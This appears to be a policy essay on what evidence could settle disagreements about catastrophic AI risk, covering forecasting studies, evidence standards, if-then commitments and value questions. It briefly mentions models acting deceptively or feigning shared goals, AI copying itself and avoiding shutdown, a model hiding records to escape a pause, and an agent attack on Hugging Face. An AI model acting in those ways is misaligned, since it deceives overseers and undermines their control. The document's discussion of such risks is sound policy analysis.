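Whether Gamma or Beta looks better depends on whether one counts only false alarms or only misses. Gamma was right every time it warned but did not warn about 30 of its 40 dangers. Beta missed fewer dangers, but about two-thirds of its warnings were wrong.

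Outsiders with access to a model can check a warning fairly easily, because they know what to test. Misses are much harder to find, since nobody has told outsiders where to look and many of the models are secret. Suppose outsiders found only 4 of Alpha's 22 misses. Alpha would then seem to have warned about 18 of 22 dangers, or 82%, when it had actually warned about 18 of 40, or 45%.

Only an auditor with inside access could count the other 18, and the same auditor could see why Alpha had missed them. If internal messages showed that staff already knew about 9 of the 22, the company would have withheld those, and the other 13 would be failures of competence.

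The evaluators score abilities and behaviour rather than real-world damage because damage also depends on how well people defend themselves. Amodei's forecast about a swarm taking over the internet needs a similar test. Before September 2027, evaluators could run agents on a large, isolated copy of many different networks and measure how far the agents spread.

Thirty warnings are also a small sample. Even if they were independent, Alpha's score of 60% would be compatible with a true reliability between about 42% and 75%.

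People have already tried simpler versions of this. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo grades his own August 2021 essay, which predicted the following five years. His willingness to be graded is commendable, but a company whose reputation depends on the grade should have someone else do the grading.

### What has changed minds so far

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paired people worried about AI risk with sceptics to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. Neither group was a random sample. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy,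 which paid for the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement.

The participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried people who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

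Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

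That figure is an average over both possible answers, so one answer could still change someone's mind a great deal. To illustrate what a fairly informative question looks like, Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a worried person who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. A no would raise it to 29.7%. Her present estimate has to equal the average of the two:

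0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A yes would reassure her greatly, but she doesn't expect to get one.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in making AI do what people intend, while the sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. An experiment that persuaded one group might therefore not persuade the other. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to what the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023, although the agents involved didn't have to support themselves or resist a shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would be an easy way to find out whether the attack changed any minds.

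Much of their disagreement was about timing. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population, the sceptics' median probability was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

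A second attempt started with a workshop in July 2025. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, spent two days there with Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland from the "AI 2027" side and Kapoor and Narayanan from the other published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Carlini, who had brought the group together.

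They listed 11 points of agreement. For example, they agreed that AI would probably soon match experts on most existing tests, but that in 2029 it might still fail to book a flight. They also agreed that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. That estimate is awkward for both camps, although nobody had said how large a speedup would count as dramatic. The prediction would have been much better if they had given a number.

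The two camps have identified recursive self-improvement in AI as an event that could settle much of their dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor have said they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says this will happen within 2 to 10 years, and calls it the camps' biggest disagreement. But by the time it happened, there might be little time left to act on the answer.

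Smaller pieces of evidence have moved some forecasters. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their predictions for superhuman programming during 2025, then brought them forward again in early 2026. A shared experiment can also narrow a disagreement. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), two camps of psychologists who disagreed about how much minority group members stand out to observers moved closer together after seeing the results of a joint study. The forecasters in 2023 had no new experiment to examine, and nobody can run an experiment on extinction.

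The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that by 2030, questions from the institute's 2022 tournament will show whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk from less accurate forecasters. If the best forecasters turned out to be mostly worried, or mostly calm, everyone else would have some reason to move towards their view.

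### How much evidence to wait for

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed California's SB 1047.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a new kind of accident leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine flights before it exploded on its tenth launch. Calls for more research can also be a way to delay regulation, as they were for cigarette makers.

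They point out that five of the 17 authors had ties to technology businesses that the article didn't disclose. That is a fair complaint about the article, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Their most useful idea is to apply different standards of evidence to different kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how a developer works and what it records, like a requirement for nutrition labels. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because governments get evidence through process rules.

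Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents and requiring outside risk assessments. In February 2025 the United States had only one fully in place, a government institute for studying AI, though state laws have since added others. None of the seven governments they examined let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Such comparisons would make it easier to show that a company had been careless.

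They dismiss the downsides too quickly. They call the downside of registering some models unnecessarily "practically negligible", which is probably true of a short form but not of a full outside assessment. They do answer the objection that process rules may lead to stricter ones, arguing that evidence serves its purpose if it persuades legislators to go further.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. In 2025 Bommasani, Narayanan and others recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harm and legal protection for outside researchers. Most of these are process rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also supports acting before anyone has observed harm, and counts modelling, simulated attacks and historical experience as evidence. The camps still disagree about how much of this evidence is needed to justify a substantive rule, such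 as a limit on the speed of AI development.

Legislators and agencies also get much of their evidence from people who have already chosen a policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which classifies the evidence in public comments on US AI policy, calls such people "issue advocates". Results that both sides had agreed in advance to accept would be more useful to an official than studies each side had picked for itself.

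### Rules triggered by findings

Governments can also decide now how they will respond to a certain finding. Karnofsky calls this an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. Companies' safety frameworks already work roughly this way, but a law could make the delay compulsory.

People who disagree about when or whether the capability will arrive can accept the same rule. Those who expect it next year think the rule will matter soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect the rule to impose little more than the cost of testing. As Transformer noted, Bommasani and colleagues' proposal to match policies to possible findings closely resembles this approach.

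The rule works only if the finding is precise. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six candidate capabilities, but someone still has to turn each into a test with a threshold score. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) found that xAI was then the only company whose framework named the tests it would use, and even xAI hadn't decided which scores would trigger a response. Because tests are imperfect, Karnofsky recommends acting when a model gets close to the threshold.

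Companies can also move the threshold as they approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what people would have written in 2020. They might well have promised to stop if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals, and models have since done both. A sceptic could answer that the old threshold was too low, because no catastrophe followed. That might be right, but the sceptic could say the same about every threshold until a catastrophe happened. A law could deal with this by stating in advance what evidence would justify a change and by letting someone other than the developer decide. A voluntary rule isn't enough, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its promise to pause.

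Abaluck worries that a dangerous capability may appear before anyone measures it, so he would have rules triggered by forecasts rather than measured capabilities. AI systems with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes would continually estimate the chance of a disaster. If the estimate rose too high, development would pause until it fell. He accepts that these forecasters aren't ready, because the best models are about as accurate as the median member of the public but still worse than superforecasters. The AI forecasters would also need complete records, and a company or model trying to avoid a pause would have a reason to hide some.

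### When the evidence is the harm itself

Some claims about dangerous capabilities can't be fully tested in advance because only a disaster would prove them conclusively. Researchers can test individual steps that could lead to one, but someone still has to judge how those steps would combine.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Helen Toner leads, recommends separating ignorance from chance. It gives the example of a six-sided die on which one side definitely has a star and three more might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. Looking at the three uncertain sides would narrow that range without anyone rolling the die. Inspecting a developer's internal tests could likewise narrow the range of estimates for AI risk. If the range stayed wide after several inspections, legislators would learn that they had to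 decide without knowing how large the risk was.

Dated forecasts can still help. In a companion survey to Saeri and colleagues' study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. They counted more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, all 18 would fail to occur only about 15% of the time:

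0.9^18 = 0.15.

The risks are related, so a complete absence of catastrophes would be less surprising than if the risks were independent. It would still be a reason to trust the experts less. However, they assumed business as usual, so they could reasonably say that new safeguards had prevented catastrophes.

Some measures are worth taking now, whichever side is right, because they are fairly cheap and produce evidence. *Common Ground* calls for developers to disclose their safety measures and for independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training. It also calls for better protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and for more technical experts in government. Its authors all fear rapid progress in secret, though they disagree about whether it will happen. These measures will help to show that stricter rules are unnecessary if the sceptics are right, and will give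 governments some warning if the developers' side is right.

The agreement does not extend to measures that would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Producing useful evidence would not be enough to justify such a delay.

### What evidence can't decide

Two people could agree on every fact in this dispute and still want different laws. Suppose both believed that continuing AI development at full speed had a 1% chance of killing most of humanity and would bring cures for several diseases ten years sooner. A cancer patient might accept that risk to get the cures sooner, while a healthy parent might not.

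The 2023 forecasters' comments showed that their probability estimates did little to settle how governments should respond. One of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity exactly as they would to a 25% chance. Abaluck says that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action, but leaves the threshold for another study. Researchers could estimate what each threshold would cost and how many lives it might save, but those estimates wouldn't settle how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a faster cure, or how much weight to give people who haven't been born.

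Evidence also cannot settle who should choose. A company's board answers to its shareholders and a president answers to voters, but an engineered pandemic would also kill people in countries that had no say. Researchers can find out whether an agency is competent or whether a company keeps its promises, but whether either has the right to accept a risk on behalf of everyone else is a political question. Amodei, Altman and their critics have no more authority to answer it than anyone else affected by the result.
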